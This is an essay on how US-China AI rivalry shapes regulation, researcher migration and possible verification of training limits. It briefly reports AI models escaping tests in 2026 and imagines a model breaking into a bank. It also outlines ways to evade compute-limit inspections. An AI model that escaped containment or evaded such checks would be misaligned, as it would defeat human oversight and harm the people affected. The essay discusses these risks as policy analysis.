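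The Commission's choice of which duties to delay supports this reading. It gave relief to the many ordinary European companies that build or use high-risk systems, and left the duties on frontier model developers in place. If its main aim had been to catch up in frontier models, it would have started with the duties on their developers. Keeping those duties does Europe little harm, however, because they fall mostly on American companies. Governments were less firm when European developers had something to lose. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models, partly to protect the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha.

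The United States also put pressure on Europe. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". That same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Vance's speech probably did not prompt the withdrawal, since officials must have prepared the announcement before he spoke. But months of American pressure may have contributed to the omnibus, since Trump had threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

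The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and has promised faster permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently. This would reward developers for meeting an environmental limit, whereas Trump's order treats such limits as obstacles. Large data centres in the EU must also report their energy and water use.

National conditions can matter more than European plans. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in effect stopped new connections around Dublin for several years. In December 2025 the regulator allowed connections again, but required new data centres to provide their own generation or storage and to match 80% of their annual demand with new renewable power. Ireland has no lead in AI to protect, and it tightened and loosened its rules according to the state of its grid.

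### Britain's testing without a law

Britain has moved closer to the American position without repealing much. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up a government institute to test frontier models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. When the Labour government took office in 2024, it promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

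Britain created "AI growth zones" where data centres get quicker planning decisions and grid connections. Ministers mostly spoke of economic growth, but Britain also wants investment from American AI companies, which gives it a reason not to annoy them or their government. Britain's AI testing institute has continued its work and found serious problems in both American and Chinese models, but it can't stop a model's release.

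### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can't make advanced chips, but they have money, land and cheap energy. Carchidi and Soliman describe both as trying to build their own AI industries and outdo each other in the region. Both countries need American export licences to do this, and in return Washington has asked mainly for investment and distance from China.

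In an early bargain, G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with Chinese business ties, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. Carchidi and Soliman see the partnership as an American attempt to control the spread of advanced chips while also drawing the Emirates away from Chinese suppliers. These aims were in tension, because drawing the Emirates away meant offering them something better. The partners later scaled back some of their ambitions.

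The Trump administration offered much more. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to align their security rules with American ones. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, and made its own investment pledges.

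The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors each for G42 and Humain, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was 7% of the yearly maximum Reuters had reported for the Emirates. American officials evidently still worried that China might get the chips or access to them. Since November 2026 the remote-access rule has also limited what Gulf data centres can rent to Chinese companies.

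The main conditions of these deals govern who may own and use the chips. They neither require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release nor limit power plants' emissions. Microsoft and G42 promised to develop AI responsibly, but such a general promise doesn't give anyone the right to halt a project.

The Gulf states had few limits to relax. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE had a binding safety law for frontier models, and Abu Dhabi has no elected local council that can refuse a data centre site. In April 2025 Saudi regulators proposed letting foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law, to attract customers who worry about Saudi rules on data.

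Rivalry clearly sped up the buildout in the Emirates. The Emirates could bargain for chips partly because China was the alternative supplier, and American officials approved the exports partly to keep China out. The deals may also weaken restraint in the United States, because an American company that meets local opposition to a data centre can more believably threaten to build it in Abu Dhabi, which would welcome it.

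### Leaders, followers and bystanders

| Government | Position in the contest | Limits added or kept | Limits delayed, weakened or missing | Likeliest reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Six or seven months behind | Labelling, companion and agent rules; clean-power targets | Parts of the 2023 draft rules; assessment of internal models | Political control, help for domestic companies |
| European Union | Few frontier developers | Duties on the largest models; energy reporting | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | Late standards, business costs, some American pressure |
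| Britain | Few frontier developers, strong testing | Government testing of models | Promised law on powerful models | Growth, relations with Washington |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Buyers of American chips | Security conditions on chips | No binding frontier safety law | Investment, little local opposition |

Whether a government leads or trails in AI doesn't predict whether it relaxes or tightens its limits. The United States has dropped safety and environmental rules even though it leads, while China has added them despite being behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may race because it sees its only chance to overtake the leader. That would apply to China only if its leaders thought the decisive moment was near, and their plans suggest they don't.

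The governments that loosened their rules all faced pressure from businesses that would bear the cost of them. Rules usually survived where the state had its own reason to keep them, such as censorship in China or a strained grid in Ireland. Rivalry affected the speed of construction more consistently than it affected the rules. Every government in the table promoted data centres, and the Gulf states got many of their chips because of the rivalry.

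These cases aren't independent, because European and British officials made their decisions under American pressure. Some of their loosening may therefore be an indirect effect of a race in which they hardly take part. Most of China's rules haven't yet burdened a leading developer much. Its commitment to them will face a harder test if the compulsory standard for AI agents takes effect and a company such as Moonshot has to hold back a model that could close the gap with the United States.

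## How does competition for researchers affect restraint?

Government policies on foreign researchers may affect restraint, because researchers carry knowledge of AI's dangers across borders and can leave a country whose rules they dislike. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China. An American official could conclude that the United States should have tried harder to keep him, or that it should never have trained him, and governments have acted on both ideas.

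### Where researchers train and work

Skilled researchers are scarce for much the same reason as chips, because training a researcher takes years and so does building a chip factory. Experienced researchers also know a lot that nobody has written down, such as why a training method fails at large scale. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) calls this the "tacit layer" of knowledge and says it stops moving when people stop moving.

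Some of the best figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of the papers it receives. The think tank MacroPolo sampled its authors in 2019 and 2022, using the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report these results:

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
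|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

China has gained more ground since. In 2025 it overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts China's share of the world's top AI researchers at about 37%. Paper counts leave out researchers whose employers don't let them publish, and this omission matters most at the frontier companies.

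Most Chinese researchers who were already established in America have stayed, despite fears that they would take their skills home. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had taken their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had left for Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. The ten included Yang and another company founder, so even a few departures can matter.

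Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. It fell by 80% in the last year alone, which implies that it had already dropped by about 45% before then. China also needs American training less than it did. Rogelberg (2026) describes a study of the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers, which found that only about a quarter had studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China.

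### Recruiting some, keeping others out

A government that expects AI to decide which country is stronger has reason to recruit the best researchers from anywhere, but also to keep out any who might pass secrets to a rival. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on AI recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to everyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. It also recommended closer vetting of students and researchers with ties to foreign militaries. Congress has not enacted the green-card proposals.

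The Trump administration has instead made it harder to hire foreigners. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, which had cost employers $2,000 to $5,000. According to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*, the president's proclamation cited misuse of the programme, which it said threatened national security by discouraging Americans from careers in science and technology.

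Rivalry with China does not explain the H-1B fee well. Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers* reports that Indians have received over 70% of H-1B approvals in recent years, and that the administration's main complaint was that employers were replacing Americans with cheaper foreign labour. The administration has also restricted many other kinds of immigration.

The government is not currently collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge in Boston ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Trump extended it for another year on 18 September, but a judge in California blocked it on 30 September because agencies had skipped the required rule-making. A separate proposal for a fee of $103,265 is still pending, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

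According to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*, the original fee applied mainly to people hired from abroad, and foreign graduates already in the country could often avoid it. A frontier AI company can afford $100,000 to hire someone it badly wants, but a university or a small safety non-profit may not be able to. The fee could therefore have shifted researchers from independent safety work to the companies. The pending fee would affect universities less, because it applies only to visas under an annual cap, and universities are generally exempt from that cap.

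The administration cited security more directly when defending a rule on student visas. The rule, published in July 2026, would have admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, less than many American doctorates take. Government lawyers called it critical for national security (Setty's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule* (2026)). Two weeks later a federal court struck it down, finding that officials had neither justified its costs nor properly considered improving the existing system for monitoring students (The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026)).

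China also recruits foreigners through its K visa, which took effect in October 2025. It is for young people with qualifications in science and technology, who don't need a job offer or a Chinese sponsor. The visa wasn't a response to the H-1B fee, which Trump announced less than two weeks before it took effect, because Beijing had published the plan in August. It is unclear how many AI researchers have used the visa.

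Beijing is much stricter with its own researchers. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By May 2026 people on strategically important projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). These reports rely on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to questions about the family rule.

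### The sale of Manus

Beijing grew more concerned about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, an AI agent developer, for $2 billion in December 2025. The start-up had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, calls this strategy "Singapore-washing", a way for founders to avoid interference from both the US and Chinese governments. Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Beijing tries to stop founders from moving their businesses abroad.

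In March 2026 Chinese authorities stopped two co-founders of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country. In April China's planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to cancel Meta's $2 billion purchase of the startup, which had already closed. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that Beijing wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By August Meta was preparing to undo the purchase completely (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

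Like chip export controls, the order restricted the transfer of technology to a rival without making anyone build AI more carefully. Manus can develop the same agents as an independent company.

### Are safety researchers losing touch?

Rivalry might weaken restraint by separating the people who study AI's dangers. It puts at risk a large collaboration between American and Chinese researchers, who wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

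Whether these ties are shrinking depends on the measure. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that joint AI work peaked in 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that the number of joint papers was still growing, though by only 3%. Knight, in WIRED, counted 141 collaborations between American and Chinese labs among 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, up from 134 among 4,497 the year before. Their share still fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, because the total number of papers grew faster.

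The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell from 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025, but this doesn't prove that security policy drove researchers apart. According to *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), the number of these papers rose from about 140,000 to 230,000 across all sciences, and their share fell because purely Chinese research grew faster. The share fell by only three to six percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, compared with eight to 24 in fields such as psychology and nursing. If security rules were the main cause, the sensitive fields should have had the largest falls. But Wagner counted partners from all countries, so Chinese computer scientists may have replaced American co-authors with people from other countries.

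Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the number of joint AI papers by the two countries with the number expected from each country's total international collaboration. Joint work grew between 2000 and 2021 but fell further and further below the expected level. The gap began to widen long before ChatGPT appeared or the US restricted AI chips, so the current race can't be the only cause.

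There is better evidence that political tension makes researchers cautious. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they would not accept papers from organisations under American sanctions. The list they linked to included 873 Chinese entities, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026). Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the organisers reversed the policy after four days, saying they had misunderstood their lawyers and had meant to exclude only groups such as drug traffickers and terrorists. China's largest scientific association still kept its decision not to count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing researchers' work.

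A misunderstanding of the law therefore did lasting damage. The Wire China also quotes Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, who says colleagues worry about whether even to give a talk at a Chinese university.

Little of this evidence concerns safety research specifically. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that China had been the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures stop just as the chip controls began and can't show whether American and Chinese safety researchers have collaborated less since then.

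The claim that fewer contacts would make governments less careful is also conjecture. The drafters of China's latest safety framework could learn how models misbehave from published tests, without working with the people who ran them. Personal contact may matter more for judging whether a rival means what it says. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for verifying what a rival is doing with AI are well suited to joint research. Sharing tests of whether a model could help make weapons is riskier, because they may reveal military secrets. If senior engineers at DeepSeek can't travel freely, even the safer joint research becomes harder.

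### Secrecy inside companies

Researchers can learn from a rival country's tests only if companies there keep publishing them. A company that fears Chinese copying, or whose government treats it as a strategic asset, has reason to publish less and to let fewer employees see its best models. But a company that fears its American competitors has the same reasons. No good evidence separates the two motives, so the claim that rivalry between states has made AI companies more secretive is mostly conjecture.

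If the government's licence requirement of June 2026 had lasted, Anthropic might have had to keep its foreign safety researchers away from the models that most needed checking. Such a rule could affect many people, since 69% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 had earned their first degrees abroad, though it would exempt those who have since become citizens or permanent residents.

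Visa rules could also discourage employees from reporting problems. An H-1B worker who loses a job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, so an engineer on this visa risks more than an American one by objecting to a rushed release. This is plausible, but there is no good evidence of how often workers stay silent for this reason. Some secrecy does make AI safer, because model weights are harder to steal when fewer people have access to them.

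### Do governments keep rules light to stop people leaving?

The best example of this pressure comes from a rivalry between American states. OpenAI's warning that engineers would leave California may have contributed to Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but he still signed a lighter safety law a year later.

Threats to leave the United States are less convincing. Most of the 87 researchers who stayed did so despite visa delays, accusations of spying and the China Initiative, a government programme that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of Chinese university researchers in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them. People who stayed under these conditions are unlikely to leave because their employer has to publish a safety policy. Sheehan and Zhuang list visas, suspicion and better opportunities in China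 as reasons to leave, but not AI safety rules. Younger researchers, who have fewer ties to the country, might be quicker to leave.

Manus moved abroad to escape restrictions on investment and ownership, not safety rules. Beijing responded by blocking the sale and keeping two of the founders in the country, rather than by loosening its rules. A government willing to do that has less need to please its AI companies, and could even find it easier to impose strict safety rules. But restricting travel may drive engineers away later, since those who expect to lose the freedom to travel have a reason to emigrate before they become important.

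If American officials were mainly worried about losing researchers, visa policy would be the obvious place to start. The number of researchers arriving has already fallen a lot, but the idea that safety rules would drive researchers out of the country is still conjecture.

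## Can rivals agree on limits while they compete?

A government that fears a safety limit would help its rival can ask the rival to accept the same limit. If both countries slow down, neither falls behind, and the argument that limits help rivals becomes much weaker. American and Chinese officials began a new round of talks on AI in 2026, but the measures they have announced so far don't slow AI development in either country.

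An effective limit would need four things. Both governments would have to fear the same danger enough to give something up. The rule would also have to reduce that danger. A ban on something nobody plans to build is easy to agree on but wouldn't do this. Each side would need a way to check on the other, and a response to cheating that leaves a cheat worse off than if it had complied. Quick detection is important because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can break down if cheating goes unnoticed for too long.

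The simplest response to cheating is to start building again. Governments could also cut off supplies. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, and China could hold back minerals that chipmakers need.

### How could inspectors check a limit on training?

Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until inspectors had approved the plan. That figure comes from Biden's safety order, and a treaty today would probably set a higher one, but it shows roughly what inspectors would be looking for. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore keep about 32,000 H100s busy for three months and draw about 32 megawatts, not counting cooling.

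Chips are the easiest part to track, because so few factories make them. Inspectors could start from the manufacturers' sales records and then check where each chip is, which the Chip Security Act would make easier for American exports. For example, a trusted computer in Singapore could send a coded request that only one particular chip can answer correctly. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the signal goes there and back within five milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. That would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can't make the chip's reply arrive sooner. But anyone who extracted the secret code inside the chip could move the chip elsewhere and leave a small device in Singapore to reply in its place.

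Inspectors could also visit data centres and compare serial numbers with a register. They wouldn't have to check every chip, because if 2% were missing, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. To find out how the chips had been used, inspectors could require the developer to save regular snapshots of the model during training. They would then rerun one randomly chosen stretch of the training on their own computers and check whether the result matched the next snapshot. This could expose trade secrets, so developers would probably insist that the rerun take place in a sealed facility.

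Power meters and satellite images of cooling equipment could help find undeclared sites. They work well for the largest data centres, but a 32-megawatt site would be harder to spot, because a large factory can use as much power and 32 megawatts is less than 0.01% of the generating capacity China added in 2025. A site's total power use also does not reliably show whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

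### What would remain easy to hide?

A cheat could use unregistered chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would be enough for about 20 of these runs at once. A cheat could also spread a run over many small sites. A single site with 750 H100s, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, would need more than ten years to finish the run. Forty-three such sites could finish it in three months if the connections between them were fast enough.

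Better training methods are even harder to detect. Rendall and colleagues expect that improved algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If improvements cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the same result would take about 3,600 chips after two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit to catch equally capable models.

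Some of the work that makes a model more capable happens after the main training run. A developer can teach a finished model new skills, train it on answers from a rival's model or set thousands of copies to work on AI research. Much of this looks like ordinary use from outside. A training limit would therefore work best against a sudden, very large project, and might delay more capable models by a few years rather than stop them permanently.

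### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The agreement required neither side to give up much and included no way to check that they kept to it.

In May 2026, the US and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After Trump met Xi in Beijing that month, both sides said they had agreed to start a dialogue. Bessent said it would produce a "protocol", particularly for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Rivals can agree on that fairly easily, because keeping a model from criminals doesn't slow down either country's developers.

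*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. When Xi visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control.

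On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them could be the most useful step so far, because nobody can enforce a safety standard until both sides agree on how to measure it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained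 how it would work or be monitored. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look just like one that doesn't.

Both countries can keep all these promises and still build at full speed, but the incident channel could prevent a disaster. After the escapes of summer 2026, it is realistic to worry that an American model could escape from a test and break into a Chinese bank. A quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the US government.

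### Paris, Barbados and the United Nations

Other governments have asked for more, and on 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when models reach defined levels of ability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch, but that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

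President Emmanuel Macron of France then hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six government and ten company signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

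Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have a way of shutting models down, even during training or internal use. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promised to share warnings of serious incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common level of risk at which a company must stop, so a developer could sign it and never shut down a model.

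On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

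Guterres can only propose a framework. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and Trump said in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A framework that both rivals accept within a year would probably have to be very general. Meanwhile, smaller countries could develop tests that the rivals might adopt later.

The Paris Call sets no limits on data centres' pollution or their use of water and power. At the September summit, China even agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Environmental limits depend less on a treaty than safety limits do, because people living near a data centre benefit from cleaner air whatever China does.

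### The case for making safety a joint project

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI whoever wins. They recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and with China.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI could lead to war partly because it is hard to measure. Each government can count the other's planes and missiles but may misjudge how capable the other's AI is, so both could enter a war expecting to win. A government might also fear that a rival's superintelligence could find its nuclear submarines and missile launchers, and strike first. They see reasons to doubt that either country would attack over AI soon, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would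 be much greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

A ban might fail because governments may not accept the monitoring it would need. Joint research on alignment might still succeed, and bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety could be a first step. The United States could also do the research alone and publish it, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. It shared safety technology with a rival during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

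The comparison is only partly convincing. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive, but methods that make an AI follow instructions also make it more useful to an army. Publishing a method also doesn't ensure that developers use it, and they still face pressure to skip it if it slows them down. Sharing research is therefore most promising for methods that don't slow developers much and add little military value, such as tests for whether a model is hiding its abilities.

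### The case for getting ahead first

People who want the United States to gain a lead before making an agreement doubt that China would keep its word or that anyone could catch it cheating. They can point to the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspections, and researchers can also do much AI work in secret. American journalists, courts and employees often expose what companies do, while a Chinese engineer who revealed a secret state project would risk prison. The same treaty could therefore bind the United States more tightly than China in practice.

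The country in the lead can also tolerate slower detection of cheating than its rival can. Suppose the United States and China agreed to freeze their best models while China was seven months behind. If China cheated for six months before inspectors noticed, it would almost catch up. If the United States did the same, China would be 13 months behind.

But a freeze would keep China in second place, and the further behind it was, the less reason it would have to sign. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, under which it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. Rivals can still agree when one has a large advantage, though. When the two countries agreed to restrict nuclear tests in 1963, the United States had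 more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

A bigger lead also wouldn't make China easier to inspect. If inspection is the main obstacle, governments need to develop better ways to do it, whether or not they want a bigger lead first.

### Does talk of a race prevent agreements?

People who work on exchanges between the two countries say the race framing does harm. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that it "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement." Samm Sacks heard a similar complaint from a Chinese participant in Shanghai. These people know the exchanges well but also have professional reasons to want more of them.

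American politicians can also face criticism for such contacts. When Senator Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Yet within weeks he announced talks with China, so he didn't treat that position as a reason to refuse them.

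The rest of the year followed the same pattern. Trump told American companies not to slow down, but agreed to the incident channel weeks later. The United States tightened its chip controls in November, but the two presidents still met. The two countries' armed forces also held talks that month on crisis communications and on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks.

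The two governments have talked despite the language of an AI race, but belief in the race has probably limited what they can agree on. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Cold War leaders also reached agreements despite hostile language. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist, and signed the test ban in 1963. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles in 1987. But circumstances had changed before each treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both sides, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow in 1985. The hostile language may also have delayed these agreements.

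### What the Cold War treaties limited

| Agreement | What it limited | How the sides checked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Sensors outside the other country | Underground tests |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Number of warheads on each missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | No inspections | Secret laboratories |
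| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Inspectors on site | Missiles on ships and aircraft |

Arms negotiators have had the most success limiting activities they could detect. In the talks before the 1963 test ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. The final treaty left out underground tests and banned those that each side could detect from a distance. A similar AI agreement might cover only the largest data centres, which are easier to detect.

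Limits on what inspectors can see can lead rivals to compete in other ways. After SALT I limited missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. If a treaty limited computing power, developers would probably put more effort into improving algorithms, which inspectors can't photograph.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in most ways, although having few suppliers of AI chips helps inspectors. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, without needing anything like the uranium or plutonium that goes into each new warhead. Private companies own most frontier models and sell access to them every day, unlike nuclear arsenals, which governments own and hope never to use. Limiting AI could also deprive a country of medicines, economic growth and tax revenue, whereas limiting warheads saves money.

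Leaders also agreed on what a nuclear bomb could do, because they had seen Hiroshima. Today's leaders disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good". Nuclear rivals could feel secure once each had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, even if the other had more. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point at which being slightly behind stops mattering.

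However, AI differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could help negotiators. Nuclear rivals mainly feared each other's intentions, because a missile destroys a city only if someone launches it. An AI that escapes its developers could harm both countries even if neither government wanted it to, so each has a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful.

The other big difference is how fast the technology changes. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, but the missiles it covered changed slowly. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a treaty that took as long to negotiate could be out of date before anyone signed it.
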